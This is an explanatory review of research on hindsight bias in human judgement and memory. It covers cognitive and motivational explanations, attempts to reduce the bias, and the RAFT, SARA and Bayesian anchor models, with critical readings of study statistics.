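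Changing the weight given to earlier facts can by itself raise a person's estimate of an outcome's probability. Suppose a reader starts with even odds on a battle between the British and the Gurkhas and knows two facts. One is twice as probable if the British are going to win, and the other is twice as probable if the Gurkhas are. The facts cancel out, so she puts a British victory at 50%. If hearing that the British won leads her to dismiss the fact that favoured the Gurkhas, her odds become 2 to 1 and her estimate rises to 67%, even though she has not deliberately counted the victory as evidence. The rise is smaller if she only partly discounts the fact, which formal models express as an exponent below 1 on its likelihood.

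Fischhoff considered two other explanations. People who know the ending might reason backwards from it and miss the points where events could have gone another way. Or they might start from a probability of 100%, because the event happened, and adjust downwards too little. He preferred assimilation because it best explains why people underestimate how much the ending has influenced them. The relevance ratings also suggest that insufficient adjustment is not the full explanation, since starting from a high number gives people no reason to change how relevant they think the officers' lesson was.

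But the readers rated the facts after giving their probabilities. Someone who had just called a British victory likely may have then looked for facts to justify that answer, so the change in relevance may have been a result of the bias rather than its cause. To find out which came first, experimenters have to manipulate the facts or the explanations and see whether the probabilities change.

Some evidence supports the individual steps. In two of Fischhoff's sub-experiments, readers who knew the ending said they had relied less on the passage and more on outside knowledge. Students who knew an ending also offered more reasons for their guesses about other people's answers. Fischhoff suggested that knowing what happened helps people see where to look for reasons.

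Roese and Vohs describe two later studies with similar findings. In one, by Louie, people learned that a company's shares had risen or fallen, and they mostly thought of things that fitted the result they had heard. In the other, by Carli, participants read about a romantic encounter, and some learned that it ended in rape. A week later, those participants misremembered details of the encounter in ways that fitted that ending. Knowing the outcome had changed their memory of the facts they were reasoning from, as well as the importance they gave those facts.

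The step in which alternatives become harder to imagine has held up less well in tests. Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues tested it in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (2023), first with 112 online workers and then with 166 psychology students. Everyone read short descriptions of four psychological studies. Some participants also learned the results, and others learned the results together with an explanation. All participants then explained how each study could have come out the opposite way and rated how difficult this was.

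Among the online workers, those who did not know the results mostly found the task harder than those who did, the reverse of what Munnich and colleagues had predicted. The students' ratings leaned in the predicted direction, but none of the differences was significant. Neither experiment produced much hindsight bias, so they can't show what causes it. The procedure may have prevented it. Participants explained the opposite result before judging how surprising the real one was, which is a common way of trying to reduce the bias. Those who did not know the real result had also first explained why it might occur, so they too had an explanation in mind.

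### Whether the outcome needs a cause

Assimilation is vague about what "making sense" involves. Nestler, Blank and von Collani (2008), in *Hindsight bias and causal attribution*, proposed a more specific account called causal model theory. When people learn an outcome, they look for earlier facts that could have caused it, either in the story or in their own knowledge, and then judge whether each one explains what happened. If one does, the outcome seems inevitable. The theory has two versions because psychologists disagree about how people identify causes. In one, people ask whether the supposed cause and the effect usually occur together. In the other, they look for a mechanism by which the cause could have produced the effect.

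The theory implies that an outcome with no foreseeable cause should produce little hindsight bias. *Hindsight bias and causal reasoning* (Yopchick and Kim, 2011) describes a 1991 test in which Wasserman, Lempert and Hastie told some readers of a battle story that a sudden dry-season downpour had changed the fight. Those readers showed no hindsight bias. Readers told that the British had won because of their troops' tight discipline showed as much bias as readers told only that the British had won.

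Yopchick and Kim suggest that the downpour removed the bias because rain could have helped either side. Another possibility is that the downpour explained the result to readers, but nobody could have used it to predict that result. Discipline exists before a battle, so unlike freak weather, it can make the result seem predictable. Under either explanation, knowing the outcome was not enough to produce the bias.

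Fischhoff's passages contain many possible causes, so Yopchick and Kim wrote scenarios of two or three sentences. In one, the Hutu and the Tutsi fought a battle, and the Hutus won. Some participants also read a relevant fact, that the Hutus had shown superior discipline in 90% of earlier battles. Others read an irrelevant fact, that the Hutus had begun the day by travelling west in 90% of them. In a second experiment, Yopchick and Kim reversed the outcomes, so that the disciplined Hutus lost. Each group had 25 students. The table shows the average probability each group gave the reported outcome over four such scenarios.

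| Information given | Outcome not known | Outcome known | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no added fact | 53.2% | 53.7% | +0.5 |
| First experiment, irrelevant fact | 48.4% | 55.2% | +6.8 |
| First experiment, fact that fits the outcome | 60.3% | 68.8% | +8.5 |
| Second experiment, no added fact | 52.2% | 59.8% | +7.6 |
| Second experiment, fact that fits the opposite outcome | 56.0% | 39.3% | −16.7 |

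Only the shifts of 8.5 and −16.7 points were statistically significant. Yopchick and Kim concluded that people show hindsight bias only when they have a relevant cause, and that a cause pointing to the opposite outcome reverses the bias.

The figures support this less firmly than they seem to. The irrelevant fact shifted estimates by 6.8 points and the relevant one by 8.5. Only the second shift is statistically significant, and only just, but the difference between the two is well within chance. Knowing the outcome without any added fact also raised estimates by 7.6 points in the second experiment. Groups of 25 are too small to show that outcome knowledge alone has no effect.

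The reversal is large, but it depends on an odd baseline. In the first experiment, students who read the relevant fact but no outcome rated the outcome that fitted the fact 60.3% likely. In the second, students given the same scenarios and facts, again with no outcome, rated it only 44.0% likely. If they had said 60.3% again, the baseline for the opposite outcome would have been 39.7%, and the 39.3% from students who knew that outcome would have shown almost no shift. The question always listed the reported outcome first, which may have attracted higher estimates. Yopchick and Kim also asked the students who were given no outcome to answer on behalf of people who had not read the added fact, so they were not making an ordinary forecast.

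Other kinds of study also support the theory. Munnich and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment in which Wong gave people the results of 12 studies of teaching methods, some real and some the opposite of what the studies found. People rated a result as more obvious when it came with an explanation. Yopchick and Kim cite a study by Miceli and colleagues in which hindsight bias shrank when the facts of a story appeared in random order. Random order leaves the facts the same but makes it harder to see which could have led to which.

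Explanation therefore seems to strengthen hindsight bias, at least for events. It is less clear that the bias requires an explanation, because people told only that one side won may still supply a cause from their own knowledge, and an experimenter can't easily stop them.

### How surprise can enlarge or reverse the bias

Some psychologists predicted that surprising outcomes would increase hindsight bias, because people work harder to explain what they did not expect. Others predicted that surprise would reduce the bias, because feeling surprised reminds people that they did not see the outcome coming.

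Pezzo (2003), in *Surprise, defence, or making sense*, tried to explain how surprise could either increase or reduce hindsight bias. He distinguished initial surprise at an outcome from surprise that remains after thinking about it. In his model, an unexpected result starts a search for an explanation. If the search succeeds, the surprise fades and hindsight bias grows. If it fails, the surprise persists, and the bias may shrink or reverse. Pezzo also expected little bias after an expected outcome, because there is not much to explain. He reported four experiments in support of the model.

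After a weak football team beats a strong one, a supporter who remembers that the strong team had played three days earlier may decide that an upset was always likely. If the supporter can't think of any reason for the result, they may say that nobody could have predicted it, and may even rate the weak team's chances before the match lower than they did at the time.

Ash (2006), in *Can Exposure to Post-outcome Information "Debias" the Hindsight Bias?*, compared three accounts of hindsight bias. His 133 students read an evenly balanced story about a tennis match or an ancient battle and rated how likely each side was to win. They then learned the winner. One group read nothing more, while the others read a discussion that repeated facts from the story favouring either the winner or the loser. A week later, all the students tried to recall their original ratings.

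If people simply absorb whatever information they receive, or treat surprise as a direct sign that they had expected something else, repeating the loser's advantages should reduce hindsight bias. In the sense-making account, those advantages make the result more puzzling, so repeating them should lead people to explain it more and show more bias.

| Account | After facts favouring the loser | After facts favouring the winner |
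|---|---|---|
| Assimilation | Less bias | More bias |
| Surprise as a direct sign | No bias, or a reversal | More bias |
| Sense-making | More bias | Less bias |
| What Ash found (d = 0.25 with no added facts) | d = 0.48 | d = 0.25 |

Repeating the loser's advantages nearly doubled the effect, as the sense-making account predicts. Repeating the winner's advantages did not change it, which none of the accounts predicts. But the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and Ash calculated that the study had only a 17% chance of detecting such differences. The study offers only weak evidence that reminding people of the other side's case increases the bias, and no evidence that doing so reduces it.

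The surprise ratings are also a problem for Pezzo's model, in which people who are still surprised after trying to explain an outcome should show less hindsight bias. Students rated their surprise after reading the discussion, and the group that had read about the loser's advantages was the most surprised but also showed the most hindsight bias. Perhaps these students were still at an early stage of explaining the outcome and worked out an explanation during the following week, but nobody measured this.

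This points to a general weakness of the sense-making account. If a surprising outcome increases the bias, one can say that people succeeded in explaining the outcome, and if it reduces the bias, that they failed. The account makes a prediction only when researchers separately measure how well people explained the outcome. Ash adds that the account needs a theory of what surprises people.

### Self-esteem and the wish for order

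The accounts so far treat hindsight bias as a by-product of understanding, but people may also want the past to look predictable. Fischhoff acknowledged that it is flattering to believe one would have known all along. Roese and Vohs identify the wish for an orderly world and the wish to think well of oneself as possible motives.

The evidence on order comes mostly from personality differences. According to Roese and Vohs, people with a stronger need for control or a stronger dislike of unanswered questions show more hindsight bias. This fits the motivational account but does not exclude the cognitive one. Someone who dislikes uncertainty will probably search harder for an explanation, and the explanation could then produce the bias as the cognitive account describes.

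Evidence on the role of self-esteem is mixed. Several studies found less hindsight bias after bad outcomes than after good ones, as with the laid-off workers who denied they could have seen their layoffs coming. Other studies found the opposite. After Benjamin Netanyahu lost the 1999 election for prime minister of Israel, for example, his disappointed supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents.

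Roese and Vohs offer two ways to reconcile these results. The first is that a setback affects the components of hindsight bias differently. People look for an explanation, which makes the setback seem more inevitable, but they also protect themselves by denying that they could have foreseen it. The second is that whether a setback increases or reduces hindsight bias depends on whether the person had control over it. Someone who could have acted differently has a reason to say "I never saw it coming", while a voter or sports fan isn't responsible for the outcome and can take credit for having known it would happen. Pezzo's experiments also suggest that people may need to feel responsible for a bad outcome before they become defensive.

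Yopchick and Kim show how the cognitive account could explain some of the same findings. They imagine Sally, who thinks she is clever. If she gets an A in an exam, her cleverness explains the grade, so the result seems predictable. If she gets a D, her cleverness points to the opposite result, so the grade surprises her and she says she could never have expected it. Her high opinion of her ability would produce these seemingly self-protective answers even if she had no wish to protect herself.

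Researchers could separate the effects of responsibility and expectations by varying responsibility while holding expectations constant. For example, two people could be equally confident in an investment that only one of them chose. If the one who chose it denies more strongly that the loss was foreseeable, expectations can't be the reason.

Self-esteem can't be necessary for hindsight bias in general. Students in Jerusalem had nothing to gain from a British or Gurkha victory in 1814, yet their judgements shifted towards whichever ending Fischhoff assigned them. The meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues also found the largest effects with neutral outcomes. Motives seem to increase or reduce a bias that arises without them, mainly when people judge what they themselves could have foreseen. The wish for order is harder to rule out, because it could influence even a reader who doesn't care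 who won.

### Using remedies to test the explanations

Fischhoff's warnings, appeals for greater effort and instructions to ignore the outcome did little to reduce hindsight bias. A warning ought to help if people were careless or consciously trying to look clever, so this counts against both explanations. The results are what assimilation predicts, because people who have not noticed how the outcome changed their view of the facts don't know what to correct.

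A more promising remedy is to make people think of reasons why things could have turned out differently. If hindsight bias comes from neglecting the facts that favoured other outcomes, this should lead people to give those facts more weight. In 1977, Slovic and Fischhoff told people the results of scientific studies and asked them to explain how the opposite could have happened. According to Munnich and colleagues, the bias became smaller but did not disappear.

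Roese and Vohs describe a 1988 study in which Arkes and colleagues found much the same with clinicians. The clinicians read a patient's symptoms, considered several diagnoses, such as alcohol withdrawal, brain injury and Alzheimer's disease, and learned which was correct. Some also had to give a reason why each diagnosis might be true. They still showed hindsight bias, but less than the clinicians who weren't asked for reasons.

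Writers on this remedy often cite a third study, *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), which tested whether people are overconfident because they overlook evidence against the answers they choose. It did not measure hindsight bias. In the first experiment, volunteers chose between two answers to general knowledge questions and gave the probability that they were right. They were right 62.9% of the time but gave an average probability of 72.0%, an excess of 9.1 points. For a further set of questions, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer. The excess fell to 2.8 points, partly because they became less confident and partly because they chose more correct answers.

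In a second experiment with 200 volunteers, Koriat and colleagues asked for only one or two reasons after people had chosen an answer.

| Reasons requested | Excess confidence without reasons | Excess confidence with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One supporting the chosen answer | 9.8 points | 9.4 points |
| One against the chosen answer | 7.4 points | 5.2 points |
| One of each | 6.7 points | 5.7 points |

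Writing a supporting reason made almost no difference, presumably because people had already thought of one. Writing a reason against the answer significantly improved the match between stated probabilities and the share of correct answers, although the fall in average overconfidence was not significant on its own. Koriat and colleagues excluded 11 people from that group because they had mostly written reasons in favour of their answers when asked for reasons against, which suggests that people find contrary reasons hard to produce.

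Koriat's study bears on hindsight bias only by analogy. People who have chosen an answer and people who have learned an outcome may both concentrate on the evidence that fits. Bernstein and colleagues also report that overconfidence in one's knowledge increases hindsight bias. But *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) and Ash both list Koriat's study among those in which considering contrary reasons reduced hindsight bias, a result it could not have produced.

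Sanna and colleagues suspected that thinking of ten reasons why an event could have turned out differently would make hindsight bias worse, even if thinking of one reduces it a little. Thinking of many reasons is hard, and people may take the difficulty as a sign that few such reasons exist.

The first test used the Gurkha passage with 56 students. Some were told which side had won, asked to list either two or ten ways the other side could have won, and then asked to estimate the other side's chances. Students who weren't told the outcome gave the side they were asked about a 55.2% chance on average. Those asked for two ways gave the losing side a 44.7% chance, while those asked for ten, who listed fewer than seven on average, gave it only 24.1%.

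A second experiment, with 79 students, added a group that heard the ending but listed nothing. This time, the students who knew the ending estimated the chances of the side that had won.

| Group | Average probability given to the winner |
|---|---|
| No ending heard | 48.3% |
| Ending heard, no thoughts listed | 58.2% |
| Ending heard, two thoughts about the other side winning | 54.3% |
| Ending heard, ten thoughts about the other side winning | 68.0% |

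Asking students for ten ways the other side could have won roughly doubled the hindsight shift, from 9.9 to 19.7 percentage points. Students who found the task harder also gave the winner a higher probability, with a correlation of 0.78. The content of students' thoughts alone does not easily explain the larger shift, because those asked for ten had listed far more ways for the other side to win.

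They may also have produced worse thoughts. One thought listed in the second experiment was that the Gurkhas could have tried to assassinate British commanders. A list padded with weak ideas could make the other side's chances look poor even if the participant ignored how hard it was to write. Two further studies address this objection. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias* (Sanna and Schwarz, 2003), participants listed four or twelve ways a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have turned out differently. Listing twelve increased the bias, except among people who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge. If bad ideas had caused the increase, how people explained the difficulty should not have mattered.

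In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias* (Sanna, Schwarz and Small, 2002), some participants contracted their brow muscles, as people do when concentrating, while they considered other outcomes. These participants rated the known outcome as more likely than the others did. Difficulty in explaining the known outcome can instead reduce hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs report that people who struggled to produce ten explanations of what had happened showed less of the bias than people who produced two. People thus seem to judge how inevitable an event was partly by how easily they can explain both the event and the alternatives.

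Roese and Vohs say that considering other outcomes consistently reduces hindsight bias, and they advise people to stop at two or three so that the task stays easy. The evidence that listing a few alternatives helps is weaker than the evidence that listing many makes the bias worse. In the second experiment by Sanna and colleagues, listing two thoughts lowered the estimate from 58.2% to 54.3%, but the difference was not significant. With about 20 students in each group, the true effect could have been anything from a slight increase in the bias to its complete removal. Guilbault and colleagues found that attempts to reduce hindsight bias did not reduce it overall, although they averaged across many different methods.

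What people imagine may matter as much as how many alternatives they list. Roese and Vohs note that simply picturing another outcome tends to reduce hindsight bias, but the thought can increase the bias if it also identifies a cause. For example, a coach whose player has lost a match might think "she could have won" and be reminded that the match could have gone either way. If the coach instead thinks "she would have won if she had trained harder", the coach has found an explanation for the defeat, and may now feel that anyone who had watched her train should have expected it.

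## How people rebuild the memory of what they used to think

The memory design reveals hindsight bias only in people who fail to recall their original estimate. An example is the woman who guessed that a piano has 50 keys, learned that it has 88, and then recalled guessing 80. Learning the answer can contribute to this kind of error in two ways.

Recollection bias means that knowing the outcome makes the original estimate harder to retrieve. The piano guesser would have remembered her 50 if nobody had told her the answer, but now she can't. Reconstruction bias means that when people can't retrieve their original estimate and have to guess it, their guess shifts toward the outcome they now know. In that case, the piano guesser would have forgotten her 50 anyway, but because she knows the answer is 88, she guesses that she said 80, when she might otherwise have guessed 55.

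Recollection bias doesn't necessarily move people's answers towards the truth. It makes people guess more often, but if the extra guesses fell evenly on both sides of the original estimates, the average would not change. Its main effect is to increase the number of answers that reconstruction bias can distort.

In Fischhoff's assimilation account, people lose access to their earlier view. *Hindsight Bias From 3 to 95 Years of Age* (Bernstein, Erdfelder and colleagues, 2011) describes newer theories in which the old estimate survives in memory alongside the answer, and people make errors when they try to rebuild it.

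### Estimating the two biases separately

Researchers can't directly observe whether a person retrieved a number or guessed it. *Decomposing the hindsight bias* (Erdfelder and Buchner, 1998) presents a way to estimate how often each happens from where the recalled answers fall. It uses a multinomial processing tree, a branching sequence of mental steps with a probability at each branch.

The raw data are counts of how recalled estimates compare with the originals and the correct answers. If the original estimate was too low, the recalled estimate can be even lower, the same, between the original and the correct answer, exactly correct, or too high. If the original was too high, there are five mirror-image possibilities. Counting these separately for questions whose answers people have learned and for control questions gives 20 totals.

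The table shows a simplified tree for a question whose answer the person has learned. rE is the probability of retrieving the original estimate, b is the probability that the answer biases a guess, and c is the probability that a biased guess is the correct answer itself.

| What happens | Probability | Recalled answer |
|---|---|---|
| The person retrieves the original estimate | rE | Same as the original |
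| Retrieval fails and the guess is unbiased | (1 − rE) × (1 − b) | Either side of the original |
| Retrieval fails and the answer pulls the guess | (1 − rE) × b × (1 − c) | Moved towards the answer |
| Retrieval fails and the person gives the correct answer as their own | (1 − rE) × b × c | Exactly the correct answer |

On control questions, people are not shown the correct answer, so they either recall their original answer, with probability rC, or make an unbiased guess. Recollection bias is rC − rE, where rE is the probability of recalling the original answer after seeing the correct one. Reconstruction bias is b, the probability that people who can't recall their original answer make a guess biased toward the correct one.

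Some invented counts show how the estimation works.

| Recalled answer | 100 control questions | 100 questions with the answer known |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the original | 40 | 37 |
| Moved away from the correct answer | 30 | 22 |
| Moved towards the correct answer | 30 | 41, including 4 exactly correct |

People retrieved 40% of their estimates without the answers and 37% with them, so recollection bias is 3 percentage points. The control questions show that unbiased guesses go in each direction equally often. In the last column, 22 guesses moved away from the answer, so about 44 must have been unbiased. That leaves about 19 biased guesses out of 63, so b, the proportion of guesses that were biased, is about 0.30. Four of those 19 matched the answer exactly, so c, the proportion of biased guesses that did so, is about 0.21.

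The full model has 13 parameters, including ones that allow for people hitting the original number by luck and for guesses that lean to one side even without hindsight bias. A computer finds the parameter values that make the 20 observed totals most probable. Because there are fewer parameters than totals, the model can fail to fit the data. In the study by Bernstein, Erdfelder and colleagues, it did not fit the data for children aged five and six until the researchers removed three questions.

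Because the method sorts answers into categories, it ignores how far a recalled answer is from the original. A person who guessed 50 and recalls 51 counts the same as one who guessed 50 and recalls 87. The usual version also assumes that everyone in a group has the same probabilities. Coolin, Erdfelder and colleagues point out in *Explaining individual differences in cognitive processes underlying hindsight bias* (2014) that this assumption is often false and can distort the estimates.

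### Reconstruction bias does most of the work

Erdfelder and Buchner found firm evidence only for reconstruction bias. Later studies have also found a little recollection bias. Coolin and colleagues describe a 2007 review by Erdfelder, Brandt and Bröder that covered 34 conditions from 11 studies. On average, people retrieved 3% more of their original estimates when they had not seen the answers, with individual results ranging from −5% to 22%.

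That average may be too low. Most of these studies gave each person both kinds of question, and Erdfelder and his colleagues found that learning one answer can also disrupt memory for other estimates. For example, learning the length of the Nile can make it harder to recall one's guess about the Rhine. If the Rhine is a control question, the interference lowers rC as well as rE, so it partly cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Recollection bias was indeed larger in studies that gave the answers to only one of two randomly assigned groups.

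Bernstein, Erdfelder and colleagues applied the model to 194 people aged 3 to 95. Recollection bias was about 5 percentage points at every age and never statistically significant. Reconstruction bias was significant in five of eight age groups. It was not significant among adults under 30, but with only 16 people in that group, this is weak evidence that young adults are immune.

The model also separated two kinds of error that an average shift in answers would not distinguish. Preschool children often remembered the correct answer as their original one. Older adults more often forgot their original answer and gave one that was closer to the truth but still not correct. In *Age differences in hindsight bias*, Groß and Pachur (2019) based their conclusions about older adults on nine experiments with 734 participants, which they analyzed using a version of the model that allows for differences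 between people and studies.

Coolin and colleagues looked for abilities that might explain these differences. Older adults who were better at suppressing irrelevant information showed less reconstruction bias, and those with better memory for events recalled more of their original estimates. The pattern was similar among younger adults but not statistically significant. The link between suppression and bias fits the idea that people must keep the correct answer out of mind while they reconstruct their estimates, but a correlation can't establish it.

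If most of the bias arises after retrieval fails, anything that causes forgetting should increase it. Kaida and Kaida (2023), in *Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias*, asked 63 people either 20 or 50 numerical questions and had them learn the correct answers. Three and a half hours later, the participants tried to recall their original responses. On the 20 questions that both groups had answered, the group that had to learn 50 answers showed more bias. The test statistic implies a large effect, with a d of about 1.1.

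However, when that group's recalled answers moved away from the truth, they also moved further, as one would expect from forgetting alone. The group had more of its own guesses to remember and more answers to learn, and there were no control questions. The experiment is compatible with extra reconstruction, but it can't show whether the load made each reconstruction more biased or just made reconstruction more common.

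Brain imaging offers limited evidence on this. In *Can knowledge of election results change recall of our predictions?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2019) asked people to predict vote shares in six Taiwanese mayoral elections in 2014. Between five and ten weeks after the vote, 24 of them saw the results while in a scanner and tried to recall their predictions. Parts of the frontal lobe that other researchers have linked to revising beliefs were more active when the recalled prediction had moved towards the result. Chen, Cheng and colleagues took this as a sign of reconstruction bias.

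The same regions are active when people suppress memories or recall things falsely, so researchers cannot tell from the activity which process is occurring. The behavioural evidence is also weak. The researchers reported that 21 of the 24 people showed hindsight bias for at least one city, but anyone who forgets six predictions will probably recall at least one of them as closer to the result by chance. The reported average shift of 7.75 points seems to include only the predictions that moved towards the result. One participant has an average of 30 points with only one biased prediction out of six, which would be impossible if the other five counted. The researchers say that they cannot separate recollection bias from other processes using their results.

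### RAFT: inferring the old choice from altered facts

The multinomial model estimates how often knowing the answer biases a guess, but it doesn't explain how this happens. One theory, which Fischhoff considered, is anchoring and adjustment, in which people start from the known outcome and adjust too little. Another is that they judge the question again and mistake the new judgment for a memory.

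Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Hindsight bias: A by-product of knowledge updating?*, turned the idea of judging again into a model called RAFT ("reconstruction after feedback with Take The Best"). It applies to choices between two items, such as which of two cities is larger. Take The Best is a simple rule for making such choices from cues, which are facts that tend to go with the right answer. The person considers the most reliable cue first. If it favours one item, they choose that item and ignore the remaining cues. If not, they go to the next cue, and if no cue helps, they guess.

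RAFT adds three assumptions: people who cannot retrieve their original choice make it again, they do so by trying to recall the facts they used the first time, and learning the outcome has by then filled in some of the facts they were unsure of.

In *Hindsight bias: How knowledge and heuristics affect our reconstruction of the past*, Hertwig, Fanselow and Hoffrage (2003) illustrate the RAFT model with a colleague, Peter, who bet a few months before the 2000 US presidential election that Al Gore would beat George W. Bush. After the Supreme Court settled the result, Peter recalled having picked Bush. The table lists Peter's cues in order of reliability and shows how RAFT could explain his error.

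| Cue | Gore, before | Bush, before | Gore, after | Bush, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises economic prosperity | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Has charisma | No | Unknown | No | **Yes** |
| Is a president seeking re-election | No | No | No | No |
| Belongs to the party in power | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Before the election, the first three cues do not separate the candidates, so Peter relies on the fourth and picks Gore. Afterwards, Bush's victory suggests to Peter that Bush has charisma, which is the second cue. When Peter tries to work out whom he picked, he follows the same rule, but now stops at the second cue and concludes that he picked Bush.

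Changing a belief after learning an outcome can be reasonable. Suppose Peter thinks that charismatic candidates win 70% of the time and other candidates win 30% of the time, and that there is a 50% chance Bush is charismatic. By Bayes' rule, Bush's victory should raise that probability to 70%.

RAFT does not predict which unknown facts people will fill in once they learn the outcome. It allows for random errors in remembering facts, which can push a choice in either direction. These errors can explain why people sometimes show the reverse of hindsight bias.

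### Testing RAFT

To test the model, researchers need to know which facts people had. In *Cognitive Reconstruction in Hindsight* (1996), Hertwig and Hoffrage taught participants half of the saturated fat, calorie and protein values for 36 foods. Participants then chose which of two foods had more cholesterol. In a second session, some of them learned the true cholesterol values, and everyone tried to recall their choices and the values they had first learned.

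Hertwig and Hoffrage used the recalled facts to predict whether each person's recalled choice between each pair of foods would show hindsight bias, its reverse or no change. Their predictions were right 82% of the time for people who had learned the answers and 87% for those who had not. In the two studies that Hoffrage and colleagues published in 2000, the figures were 83.5% and 69.5%.

These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often people's choices stayed the same. If 80% did, someone who always predicted no change would do about as well as the model. A more informative figure comes from a 1999 version of the work by Hoffrage and colleagues, in which the model accounted for 75% of the cases where the recalled choice had changed in either direction.

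It is also unclear whether misremembered facts change the remembered choice or the reverse, because participants recalled both in the same session. Someone who wrongly remembers choosing butter might then "remember" that butter had more saturated fat. Two other results reduce this doubt. Recalled facts shifted towards the correct answer more often than away from it when people had learned the answer, and equally often in both directions when they had not. More importantly, helping people recall the original facts reduced their hindsight bias, as expected if misremembered facts change the remembered choice.

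RAFT also offers an explanation for why people show less hindsight bias on familiar tasks, a finding from Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's meta-analysis. Under RAFT, people who know less about a task have more gaps in their knowledge that the outcome can fill. Hertwig, Fanselow and Hoffrage simulated people who compared the populations of 82 German cities using eight cues, such as whether a city had a major-league football team. Each unknown fact had a 10% chance of changing to fit the correct answer. The researchers measured the bias as the gain in accuracy from the original to the reconstructed choices, as a share of the largest possible gain. It was 34% for simulated people who knew 30% of the facts and 5% for those who knew 90%.

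The result barely depended on Take The Best. A rule that counts all the facts for and against each city gave figures of 38.2% and 5.2%. This makes the explanation more robust, but it also means researchers can't tell from the amount of bias which rule people use.

Surprisingly, false knowledge reduced the bias, from 15.2% when 5% of the known facts were wrong to 9.7% when 35% were. Wrong facts made the cities look more different, so the simulated people used fewer cues to reach a decision, and an altered fact had fewer chances to change it. Much of this depends on how the simulation was set up. Most of the true facts were negative, such as a city having no football team, so random errors created extra differences. Other kinds of errors might have had a different effect.

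There is less evidence from real people. In one of the studies from 2000, participants learned facts about fictional insurance applicants and judged which of two had higher blood pressure. Among participants who learned the answers, those who remembered more facts showed slightly less hindsight bias, with a correlation of −0.15, compared with +0.11 among those who did not learn the answers. The difference is in the predicted direction, but knowledge explained very little of the variation between people.

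### SARA: making some memories easier to find

RAFT does not cover numerical estimates, which most memory experiments use. Pohl, Eisenhauer and Hardt designed a model for these in 2003, called SARA ("selective activation and reconstructive anchoring"). *A Rational Account of Anchor Effects in Hindsight Bias* (Wilson, Arora and colleagues, 2021) describes how SARA works.

In the SARA model, a person asked for a number searches long-term memory for a sample of relevant pieces of knowledge and combines them into an estimate. When the person later sees the correct answer, the mind stores it automatically and strengthens the pieces of knowledge that most resemble it. If the person has forgotten the original estimate, they search memory again to reconstruct it. The strengthened pieces are now more likely to be retrieved, so the new estimate is closer to the correct answer.

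Suppose someone is asked how old Gandhi was when he died and has five relevant memories, which suggest 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80. If each is equally easy to retrieve, her estimates will average 70. She then learns that he was 78, which makes the memories suggesting 75 and 80 twice as easy to retrieve as the others. If she estimates again, the average will be (60 + 65 + 70 + 2 × 75 + 2 × 80) / 7, or about 72. She still has the same five memories, but she is more likely to think of the two that suggest the oldest ages. This is one way that an outcome could change the importance people give to earlier facts.

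The strengthening is automatic, so it can happen even when the answer isn't believable. This is a problem for SARA.

### A rational way to combine a faint memory with a new number

In 2003, Hardt and Pohl tested how much believability matters. Participants estimated quantities such as Gandhi's age at death and gave the lowest and highest values they thought plausible. A week later, before recalling their estimates, they saw numbers, called anchors, that they believed were other participants' answers. Anchors further from the original estimate shifted the recalled estimate more, until they were so far away that people found them implausible, and then the shift became smaller. According to Wilson and colleagues, SARA does not capture this pattern.

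Wilson and colleagues explain it by treating recall as a problem of statistical inference. A person has a blurred memory of an estimate and also sees an anchor. If the person's estimates are usually reasonable, a plausible anchor is likely to be near the forgotten estimate and is therefore a clue to what it was. The best guess lies between the memory and the anchor:

recalled estimate = s + w × (a − s)

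Here s is the remembered number, a is the anchor, and w is the weight on the anchor. The weight depends on how blurred the memory is and on whether the anchor seems plausible:

w = P × σₛ² / (σₛ² + σ₁²) + (1 − P) × σₛ² / (σₛ² + σ₀²)

P is the probability that the anchor is plausible. The standard deviation σₛ measures how imprecise the memory is. The standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀ measure how far plausible and implausible anchors typically lie from the original estimate, and σ₀ is much larger. Before seeing the anchor, the person considers the two kinds equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives P, which falls as the anchor gets further from the remembered number.

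Wilson and colleagues use a remembered value of 60, with standard deviations of 10 for plausible anchors and 200 for implausible ones. They do not give a value for the blur in the memory. With a blur of 10, the equation produces these results.

| Anchor | Probability that it is plausible | Recalled estimate | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 92% | 64.6 | 4.6 |
| 80 | 84% | 68.4 | 8.4 |
| 90 | 60% | 69.1 | 9.1 |
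| 100 | 21% | 64.3 | 4.3 |
| 120 | 0.2% | 60.2 | 0.2 |

An anchor of 80 is probably plausible, and the person gives a plausible anchor half the weight, so the recalled estimate moves a little less than half the distance to it. An anchor of 120 is so implausible that the person almost ignores it. As the anchor increases, the shift grows and then shrinks, as it did in Hardt and Pohl's experiment.

The model therefore reproduces the shape of the results, but Wilson and colleagues judged the match by comparing curves and did not fit the model to individual people. The model also treats anchors above and below the original estimate alike, although anchors below it had a larger effect in the data.

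Using the anchor is rational in this model because it makes recall more accurate. With a blur of 10, memory alone has a typical error of 10, and adding an anchor known to be plausible reduces that to about 7. But the anchor helps this much only if the person's estimates tend to be close to plausible anchors. Someone whose guesses are often far off should give the anchor much less weight, and if they overestimate how accurate their guesses are, their recalled estimate will shift too far towards it.

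Hardt and Pohl's participants also thought they were seeing other people's guesses, which they were free to doubt. A person who learns that a piano has 88 keys has no reason to doubt the answer, but it may still be a poor clue to their original guess. The model can account for this if "implausible" means only that the answer and the guess are unlikely to be related.

### Where the accounts disagree

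The three accounts agree that hindsight bias arises mostly when people reconstruct their earlier judgments, but they disagree about what learning the answer changes and when it would have no effect.

| Account | What the answer changes | When the bias should disappear |
|---|---|---|
| RAFT | Facts the person was unsure of | The person recalls all the original facts correctly |
| SARA | How easily related memories come to mind | The answer strengthens no relevant memory |
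| Wilson and colleagues | The best guess about the forgotten estimate | The person remembers the estimate exactly, or the answer is no clue to it |

According to RAFT, someone who has forgotten a choice but remembers every fact behind it should show no bias, because they would make the same choice again. In Wilson's model, they could still be biased, because the answer remains a clue to the forgotten choice. Helping people recall the facts reduces the bias, which favours RAFT over Wilson's model, at least for choices.

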